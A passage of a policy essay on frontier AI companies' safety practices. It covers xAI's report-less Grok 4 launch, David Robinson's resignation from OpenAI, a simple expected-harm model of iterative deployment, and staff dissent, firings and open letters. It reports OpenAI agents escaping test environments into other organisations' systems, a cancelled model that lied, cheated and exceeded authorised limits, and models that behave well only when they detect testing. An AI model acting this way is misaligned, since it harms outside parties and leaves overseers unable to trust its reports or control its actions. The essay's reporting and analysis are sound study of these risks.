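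xAI soon provided a case of a powerful model released with little public evidence of safety. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after an earlier Grok model had praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. xAI published no safety report with Grok 4. In May 2024 it had joined other companies in promising to publish a safety framework, but it had produced only a draft and had missed its own deadline for finishing it.

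xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, but Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless. Both worked for competitors. Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its report, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that it was not a frontier model.

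xAI published a report on Grok 4 and a finished framework in late August, about six weeks after the launch. In the meantime, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Musk has not explained the missing report. Haste, a tiny safety team or indifference to paperwork could each account for it, and nothing public connects it to a belief that technology is good.

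A company that uses iterative deployment to learn should still record what it knew before each release, so that it and others can see which predictions were wrong.

### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* explains that he is not a programmer and did not come from Silicon Valley. When he joined in 2023, he doubted both the triumphant and the apocalyptic accounts of AI, but after three years there he could no longer dismiss the warnings of catastrophe.

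Robinson mainly criticises OpenAI's method. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces a passage from TechCrunch in which he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error". But he argued that looking for problems and then improving the guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", and he thinks the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He pointed to incidents that year in which OpenAI's agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. PBS reported that the company paused some evaluations afterwards.

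Robinson also quoted Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher and new member of OpenAI's board. Christiano had written on joining that rapid progress in AI carried a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson argued that if so, companies have to get things nearly right the first time. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

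Robinson traces trial and error to Silicon Valley's confidence that it can always fix whatever goes wrong, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of his essay. Another Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), adds that he thinks dangerous technology calls for a humility that Silicon Valley's culture lacks. The confidence he describes is close to the claim that more technology is the best remedy for the harms technology does. That claim is narrower than the view that technology is good, and an executive could hold it while fearing AI a great deal.

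Robinson's essay is strong eyewitness evidence on some points. He worked on many launches, so he was well placed to judge whether people had time to be careful. He wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes. He was less well placed to know why OpenAI adopted the method, because he arrived after the launch of ChatGPT. The rush could have come from competition as easily as from confidence.

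According to 凤凰网, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that people raise moral objections only after leaving AI companies with valuable shares, and a few suspected a publicity stunt for OpenAI's share sale. Robinson acknowledged he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. His finances might explain why he felt free to speak, but they don't affect whether his argument about trial and error is right.

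### Nuclear-style care, and OpenAI's reply

Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He said he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down.

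Redundancy works well when the layers fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one in 1,000. But if a single mistake can disable all of them, the third safeguard adds almost nothing. Robinson noted that Anthropic had switched off its own protections through a configuration error. A nuclear engineer would look for such shared weaknesses before starting a reactor, and an AI company could hire people to do the same.

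AI companies would find it harder to match the nuclear industry's knowledge of its own machines. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might overheat because they understand the physics. Robinson admits that AI researchers have no complete definition of alignment and only coarse ways to measure it, and that a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. He therefore also asks for a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger systems. That could take years and would delay some medical and other benefits. He doubts that companies will accept such a delay on their own, and wants "stronger incentives for safety" to come from outside them.

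Responding to the essay, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He listed several changes: stronger security in research and testing, training that teaches models to complete tasks responsibly, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that catches worrying behaviour earlier.

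Days before the essay appeared, OpenAI dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its most capable public model. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorised limits and report its actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards.

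The cancellation is better evidence in OpenAI's favor than the statement, because cancelling a launch costs money and helps competitors. It shows that a safety test could still stop a release, which counts against the idea that the company always puts speed first. Robinson could reply that one cancellation doesn't change the usual pace. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation. In 2019, OpenAI took nine months to release the versions of a single, much weaker model.

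Holding back a release also doesn't help when the danger comes before launch. An agent that can get out of a test environment exposes other people before anyone has decided to launch it. Iterative deployment is based on the assumption that public exposure begins at launch, so it doesn't address this risk, and the company also needs a rule for when to stop training or testing.

### When harm grows faster than safeguards improve

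Robinson claims that failures will keep happening and that each will do more harm. OpenAI can reply that failures also become rarer as it learns. A simple model shows when they become rarer fast enough to offset the greater harm from each one.

Let p be the chance that a release causes a serious failure, and H the harm if it does. The expected harm is p × H. Suppose that the company learns from each release, so that the chance of failure on the next one is r times as large, with r below 1. Suppose also that the next model is more powerful, so that a failure would do k times as much harm. After n further releases the expected harm is

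p × H × (rk)^n

Each release is less dangerous on average than the last if rk is below 1, and more dangerous if rk is above 1, even though failures are becoming rarer.

Suppose a first release has a 20% chance of a failure that would do $1 million of damage, and each later release cuts the chance of failure by 30% (r = 0.7). If the damage a failure would do grows by 30% with each release (k = 1.3), then rk is 0.91 and expected harm falls by 9% each time. If the damage doubles with each release (k = 2), then rk is 1.4 and expected harm rises by 40% each time.

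| Release | Chance of failure | Expected harm if k = 1.3 | Expected harm if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 6th | 3.4% | $125,000 | $1.1 million |
| 11th | 0.56% | $78,000 | $5.8 million |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a company's safety record can mislead it. The chance of failure falls at the same rate whether k is 1.3 or 2, and in both cases the company has about a 98% chance of seeing no failure from the 11th release to the 20th. Its managers would reasonably feel that the method was working. To find out which case they were in, they would have to estimate how much damage a failure could do, which they couldn't learn from a clean record. Diane Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where the safe return of shuttle flights reassured engineers about a seal that was still dangerous.

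If each release is 70% as likely to fail as the one before, the possible harm can grow by a factor of up to about 1.43 per release without raising expected harm. If the possible harm doubles with each release, the company must at least halve the chance of failure each time to keep expected harm from rising.

Speed affects both r and k. A company that releases a new model every few weeks has less time to study the last one, which pushes r towards 1. If the new model works differently, old fixes may not carry over, and r could exceed 1. A bigger jump in ability between releases raises k. The argument for learning by deployment therefore supports small steps with long gaps between them, and gives little support to rapid releases.

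A company can also reduce k by limiting who gets a model and what the model may do. When OpenAI hosts a model on its own computers, it can withdraw a bad version, as it did with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Once people have downloaded a model, as they did with GPT-2, OpenAI can't get the copies back. The same fault could therefore do much more damage in a downloadable model.

Defenders of iterative deployment might fairly object that the model leaves out the benefits of each release, which also grow. If the benefits double along with the harms, a rising expected harm may be worth accepting, just as people accept more total road deaths when they travel much more. This reasoning doesn't apply to a harm that would kill everyone, because no one would be left to benefit.

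### Failures that nobody can undo

Learning by deployment, like learning from plane crashes, works only if people survive the failure and can apply the lesson. When they might not survive, expected harm is also a poor guide to release decisions, because an average over many trials is of little use to a civilisation that has only one trial.

William Saunders, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, predicted that companies would make a series of high-risk decisions as their systems improved, "each time rolling the dice" on whether a system had become truly dangerous. Suppose each release carries a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. If the companies learn nothing about that disaster, the chance that it happens within 50 releases is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If they cut the chance by 30% after every release, the total chance never rises much above 3%, however many releases follow.

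Much therefore depends on whether companies can learn about an irreversible disaster without having one. Aviation investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes, and OpenAI's argument for continuity amounts to a hope that AI will be similar. If models improve gradually, a small failure should come before a large one. The incidents of 2026 give this hope some support because they gave warning while doing limited damage.

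But steady improvement in a model's abilities can produce a sudden change in what it can do. An attack might take ten steps, all of which have to work. A model that manages each step 80% of the time will complete the attack in about 11% of its attempts, and one that manages each step 95% of the time will complete it in about 60%. A company that tracked only the individual steps would see ordinary progress, even though the attack had become more than five times as likely to succeed.

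Warnings may also fail to appear. A model that behaves well whenever its situation looks like a test would produce reassuring test results until it was capable enough to do serious harm. Early users might not reveal the problem either, because most of them never give a model the opportunity or power to do anything drastic. Then r would stay at 1 for the worst disaster even as companies got better at preventing ordinary failures.

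Saunders concludes that when people could not recover from a failure, they should fear the harm from acting more than the harm from waiting. The deaths that Andreessen blames on delay are also irreversible, but the survivors can still find the cure or decide that they waited too long, whereas nobody could correct a decision that led to extinction.

For someone like Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of an irreversible AI disaster at effectively zero, learning by deployment is a sound policy as long as safeguards improve fast enough. Sam Altman can make this argument less easily, because in 2023 he signed a statement that treated extinction from AI as a serious risk. If it is, then before OpenAI trains or releases a model, it needs good evidence that the model can't cause an irreversible failure, and it can't get that evidence by waiting to see what goes wrong.

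## Dissent inside the companies

When a disaster would do too much harm for a company to wait and learn from it, the company has to listen to employees who see it coming. Employees have less reason to speak up if they expect managers to ignore them, or if they could lose their jobs or savings for it. Several people who objected at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have described what happened to them, some under oath. They mostly blame dishonesty, money or competition, and rarely a belief about technology.

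### Timnit Gebru and Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the harms AI could do. She and colleagues at Google and the University of Washington wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It argued that ever larger models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from unchecked text, and write so fluently that readers assume the models understand what they write.

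That November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if they did not answer. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities in an email to an internal mailing list. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

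Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The criticism may have been fair, but adding a few references usually fixes such a fault, and an academic conference accepted the paper. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at Google, but didn't say the company had been wrong. In February 2021 Google also fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her work messages for evidence of how managers treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

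Internal documents that Reuters obtained in December 2020 bear more directly on optimism. They show that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers writing about recommendation software to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Few companies have put such a request in writing. But recommendations were part of Google's business, and the company was building language models into its search engine, so a manager with no strong views on technology could have made the same request to protect that business.

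### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. The four directors who removed him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They did not need the investors' consent because OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the business.

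Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Within three days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever signed it too and wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned five days after the board removed him, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

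Accelerationists celebrated Altman's return as a defeat for the "decels", their name for people who want to slow AI down. They had some basis for this view, since Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism and Sutskever was worried about superintelligent AI. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and wrote that it could have held back the benefits of AI.

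The directors' explanation, however, was about Altman's honesty. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about three days during the crisis, wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the firm reached these conclusions.

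More evidence emerged in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission came to trial in Oakland, California. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman displayed a "consistent pattern of lying", Reuters reported. He confirmed that Altman had set executives against one another. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). McCauley didn't trust him either, although The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she described herself as "cautiously optimistic" when she joined the board in 2018.

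Musk's lawyers used such testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sutskever and Murati both founded companies that compete with OpenAI, though Sutskever also had a financial stake in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to protect it. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's supposed lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change from its original purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors.

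Directors who get false information can't judge whether a release is safe. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered, "no." If she is right, a procedure meant to catch dangerous models could have failed without anyone arguing that the model was safe or that speed mattered more. The officials who approved the launch of *Challenger* also lacked information that people below them had.

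Altman's quarrel with Toner was more clearly about dissent. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot and criticised the corner-cutting that followed the release of ChatGPT. Altman complained that the paper could hurt OpenAI while a federal agency was investigating the company. Toner later said that he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Altman has said that he could have handled it with more grace and care. A non-profit board that controls a company exists partly to criticise it, even if a chief executive may reasonably object when a director publicly praises a rival.

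The more than 700 people who signed the staff letter could have done so for reasons other than wanting AI to go faster. Many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they would have lost a lot of money if the deal had collapsed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told a jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. The directors most worried about AI did lose power, as the accelerationists said, but the accelerationists were probably wrong about why the fight began.

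### Equity and silence

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a financial stake in the company, which vested over several years. Employees normally keep vested equity after they leave. But OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. The company also controlled the occasional sales at which people could turn their equity into cash, so a former employee could own a valuable stake and be unable to sell it.

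Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in April 2024. He believed he was giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. In May the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement's terms in Vox. Altman replied that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision allowing OpenAI to take back vested equity, and that the company had never used it. Vox then published company documents containing the provision and his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but he was responsible for the policy either way. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

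The threat could keep former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Before May 2024, nobody outside the company could tell whether a former employee said nothing because they were content or because they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. So the lack of public criticism was poor evidence that OpenAI's safety culture was healthy. Anthropic also admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and it released the people who had signed them. Companies in many industries use such terms to protect their reputations, and no public evidence connects either company's terms to its leaders' beliefs about technology.

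Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that June. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* called all 13 of them former OpenAI employees, but four still worked there, anonymously, and two came from Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas much of what worried them about AI was legal. They asked companies to:

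- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation;
- allow open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide when the other channels have failed. An employee might misjudge the danger, or reveal security details that help an attacker. But without it, a company that ignores an internal complaint can also keep outsiders from hearing it. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

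California's SB 53 later met part of the demand. It bars large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to people inside the company who can act on it. It also requires an anonymous internal channel for these reports. It doesn't protect someone who takes confidential information to a journalist or an outside researcher.

### Dismissals over confidential information

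OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had shared a document about preparing for AGI with three outside researchers, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner said he had earlier upset managers by sending directors a memo that called the company's defences against foreign spies badly inadequate. By his account, OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason he was fired. The company said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

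Aschenbrenner had already argued in his paper on growth that faster technological development could make humanity safer. If OpenAI did punish him for the memo, it punished someone who was optimistic about technology for reporting bad news.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke in that July to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

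OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company told her that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations, but gave no details. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI in effect denies that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out" and says that its work requires a high degree of trust.

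The researchers give a different account. Korbak said managers told him in person, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep advanced models easy to monitor, for instance by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

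Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which OpenAI had let her use for recruiting. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. If that is the whole story, OpenAI dismissed someone for the kind of prompt report that a good safety culture encourages. OpenAI mentioned several violations, which suggests that it would dispute this.

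The letter went to the three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. The researchers denied leaking a September story about whether the company's new Astra model was harder to monitor, and said the story had damaged their own work. They complained that the rules on talking to outsiders were still being developed during the Hugging Face investigation, so their former colleagues now had to guess what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to write clear rules and to keep its promise to give outside auditors lasting access.

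Neither side has produced documents that settle the matter. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public, and it has secrets that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. Its account would be more convincing if it showed that it had dismissed people in other departments for similar breaches. The researchers' account would be more convincing if OpenAI cut METR's access after they left. Google gave a similar reason for firing Margaret Mitchell. Safety researchers are especially vulnerable to confidentiality rules because they often need an outsider to check their work, and a manager who wants to punish criticism can enforce those rules selectively.

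Even if OpenAI was right about the three employees, the way it dismissed them could discourage others. Korbak said a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. An employee who sees this and doesn't know which rule he broke may decide not to call METR about the next incident.

### Four resignations

Jan Leike gave the best-known account of leaving a frontier company over safety. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders over its priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He called building machines smarter than people inherently dangerous, but he did not accuse the leaders of thinking otherwise.

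Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a farewell letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at the company, where people faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". He didn't say where the pressure came from or name a decision it had affected, so the letter is better evidence of his unease than of Anthropic's conduct.

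Two days later Zoë Hitzig, an economist, explained in The New York Times why she had left OpenAI. The company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, where people confided their illnesses, troubled relationships and religious doubts. Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules. She feared that the income would later tempt the company to break them, as she thought Facebook had broken its early promises about privacy. She objected to a way of making money, and her objection would apply whether or not a company's managers believed technology was good.

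Jacob Coxon, who trained AI models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. In seven posts on Twitter, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to build such AI first because nobody else would act responsibly. He urged researchers not to keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'".

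Two senior employees still at Anthropic publicly supported much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

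This was an unusual way for a company to treat a critic. It was a good sign that Anthropic's staff could discuss extinction openly, but it is weaker evidence that they could stop anything. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His colleagues could agree with that general warning without admitting that any particular decision had been wrong.

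None of the four blamed accelerationism or said that their leaders believed technology was inherently good. Coxon came closest to blaming a belief, but it was determinism, and he described people who held it while fearing what they were building. David Robinson's later essay is a partial exception because he traced OpenAI's habits to Silicon Valley's confidence that it can fix whatever goes wrong.

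People who leave may not notice an assumption they share with everyone around them, just as Robert Lund did not notice on the eve of the *Challenger* launch that the burden of proof had changed. But these four were explaining why they had given up excellent jobs, and they could easily have blamed a reckless ideology. They instead blamed products, pressure, advertising and the race, which is evidence against ideology as the main cause, at least as staff experienced it.

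### From leaving to signing

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it or stay and complain. Leaving can weaken the complaints, because those who care most about quality are often the first to go. This is a particular problem for AI companies, where a safety researcher can easily find another well-paid job.

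On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about AI systems that increasingly do the work of building their successors. They warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

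A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Signing together protects individuals, since a company can fire three researchers far more easily than 330. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously, some perhaps because they feared their employers and others because they just wanted to avoid attention.

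The statement is only a mild form of dissent. It doesn't call for any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and OpenAI endorsed it. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*), so its employees who signed were largely agreeing with their employer.

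In another letter that year, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI asked more of their employers, urging them to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place, so the signers were asking their companies to give up business.

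Neither letter contained a threat. In November 2023, however, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for jobs Microsoft had offered them, and they got their way within days. So employees of a frontier company can overrule even its board when nearly all of them act together. They have never used that power to delay a model. If a few hundred researchers refused to train one until it had passed certain tests, managers would struggle to replace them quickly, but each researcher would have to trust the others not to give in.

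Some people who signed the statement still lost or left their jobs. According to Korbak and his colleagues, Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing", which the statement made popular, and OpenAI dismissed her about nine weeks after the statement appeared. Her signature was probably not the reason, because OpenAI's head of safety and its chief research officer had also signed. Coxon, who also signed in July, resigned six weeks later.

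### Whether the critics are typical, and whether they are too rich

People who quit and speak out are not a fair sample of a company's staff, so their statements can't show what most employees think. They are probably more worried than those who stay, and some have a grudge or a new employer to promote. But many of their claims concern events, such as whether OpenAI made employees' equity depend on their silence, and one well-placed witness with documents can establish an event. Kokotajlo's complaint about his exit agreement, for example, was true whether or not he was typical of the staff.

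Claims about colleagues' opinions need more support. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear in private, and Marks agreed that more senior employees are more concerned. Marks had stayed at Anthropic, so this impression is not limited to people who resigned. But he and Hubinger both work on safety and may spend much of their time with other worried people. The many signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show that concern extends well beyond those who resign, though the signers were also self-selected and had their leaders' approval.

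Critics of the dissenters also say that it is easy to raise moral objections after becoming rich. This is true of some people, since anyone who joined OpenAI early could afford to leave. It applies less to Coxon, who told Mills that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would vest. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but his warning could only have made it less valuable. Kokotajlo also expected his refusal to sign to cost him most of what his family owned.

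Wealth can explain why a person felt able to speak, but it doesn't show that what they said was false. If money makes speaking easier, the public will hear too little from employees who can't yet afford to leave. Many are recent hires with unvested equity, and some work on models that nobody outside the company has seen.

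## Whether belief, money or rivalry explains the record

Former employees can usually describe only the company they worked for, so comparing the companies with each other and with their own pasts is a better test of whether belief shapes conduct.

### What each explanation predicts

Four main explanations compete with belief in technology: revenue and investors, rivalry between firms and with China, very fast growth, and the character of individual leaders. Any of the five could explain a hurried launch, so choosing between them requires other evidence, on which their predictions differ.

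| If this drives conduct | Then this should happen |
|---|---|
| Belief in technology | Companies with different creeds act differently under the same commercial pressure |
| Revenue and investors | Safety work survives where it helps sales, and a company with a valuable reputation is careful even when no rival is near |
| Rivalry | Companies hurry when a competitor gets close, whatever they believe, and prefer limits that bind everyone |
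| Fast growth | Warnings get lost without anyone deciding to ignore them, mostly at companies that are hiring quickly |
| Leaders' character | Conduct changes when the leader does, and stays much the same when the leader stays |

Fast growth could explain part of the record at OpenAI, where the staff more than doubled in a year and a former employee could never tell who was working on the company's promises. It is a poor explanation at other companies. Google sped up its AI releases in January 2023, the same month its parent company, Alphabet, announced 12,000 job cuts. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team after a year of cuts. Microsoft was a mature company with more than 200,000 employees when it tested GPT-4 in India without the required approval.

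A leader's character matters more. If Mira Murati's testimony about Sam Altman is true, one leader's dishonesty can disable a safeguard. But Altman was running OpenAI when it finished its slow release of GPT-2, when it squeezed the tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. His character is unlikely to have changed as much as the company's conduct did. The board's attempt to replace him in 2023 could have been a good test of how much his character mattered, but he was back within five days.

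### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google is the closest case to a natural experiment, because its competition changed suddenly while its leaders' beliefs apparently did not. Its leaders were optimists. Sundar Pichai said in 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire, and co-founder Larry Page reportedly welcomed digital minds as the next step in evolution. If optimism were enough to make a company rush, Google should have been the first to release a capable chatbot to the public.

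Google held back from releasing a chatbot to the public for almost three years. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a chatbot that could talk about nearly anything. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of its creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a public release and that executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once because the program didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

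OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At a Google staff meeting that December, someone asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean replied that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because it had more reputation to lose. Within weeks, Google was planning some 20 new AI products. The New York Times described internal slides in which managers proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk they would accept and to open a "green lane" for quicker fairness reviews.

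Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance work, had overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. Google replied that the decision wasn't hers alone.

Rivalry explains the change of pace much better than belief does. The slides are strong evidence for this because managers wrote them at the time for their colleagues. Money helps to explain the earlier caution. Advertising brought in about four-fifths of Alphabet's revenue in 2022, much of it from search. A chatbot could damage that business by giving false answers, or by giving good ones that drew people away from the advertisements. Google therefore had a financial reason to wait while it had no rival, and to move quickly once one appeared.

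A Chinese rival can have a similar effect. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a cheap model that performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best, Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". By his own account, then, competition was changing the company's schedule. But ChatGPT, Bard and GPT-4o all came out in a race between American companies, so Chinese competition explains less of the record than companies' appeals to it might suggest.

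Google's case shows that optimism alone doesn't make a company hurry. We can't tell from it whether a more fearful company would have held back its chatbot even after ChatGPT was released.

### Five creeds and one index

The broadest comparison of the companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping very powerful AI under control), governance, and information sharing. They considered 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and the companies' survey answers. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

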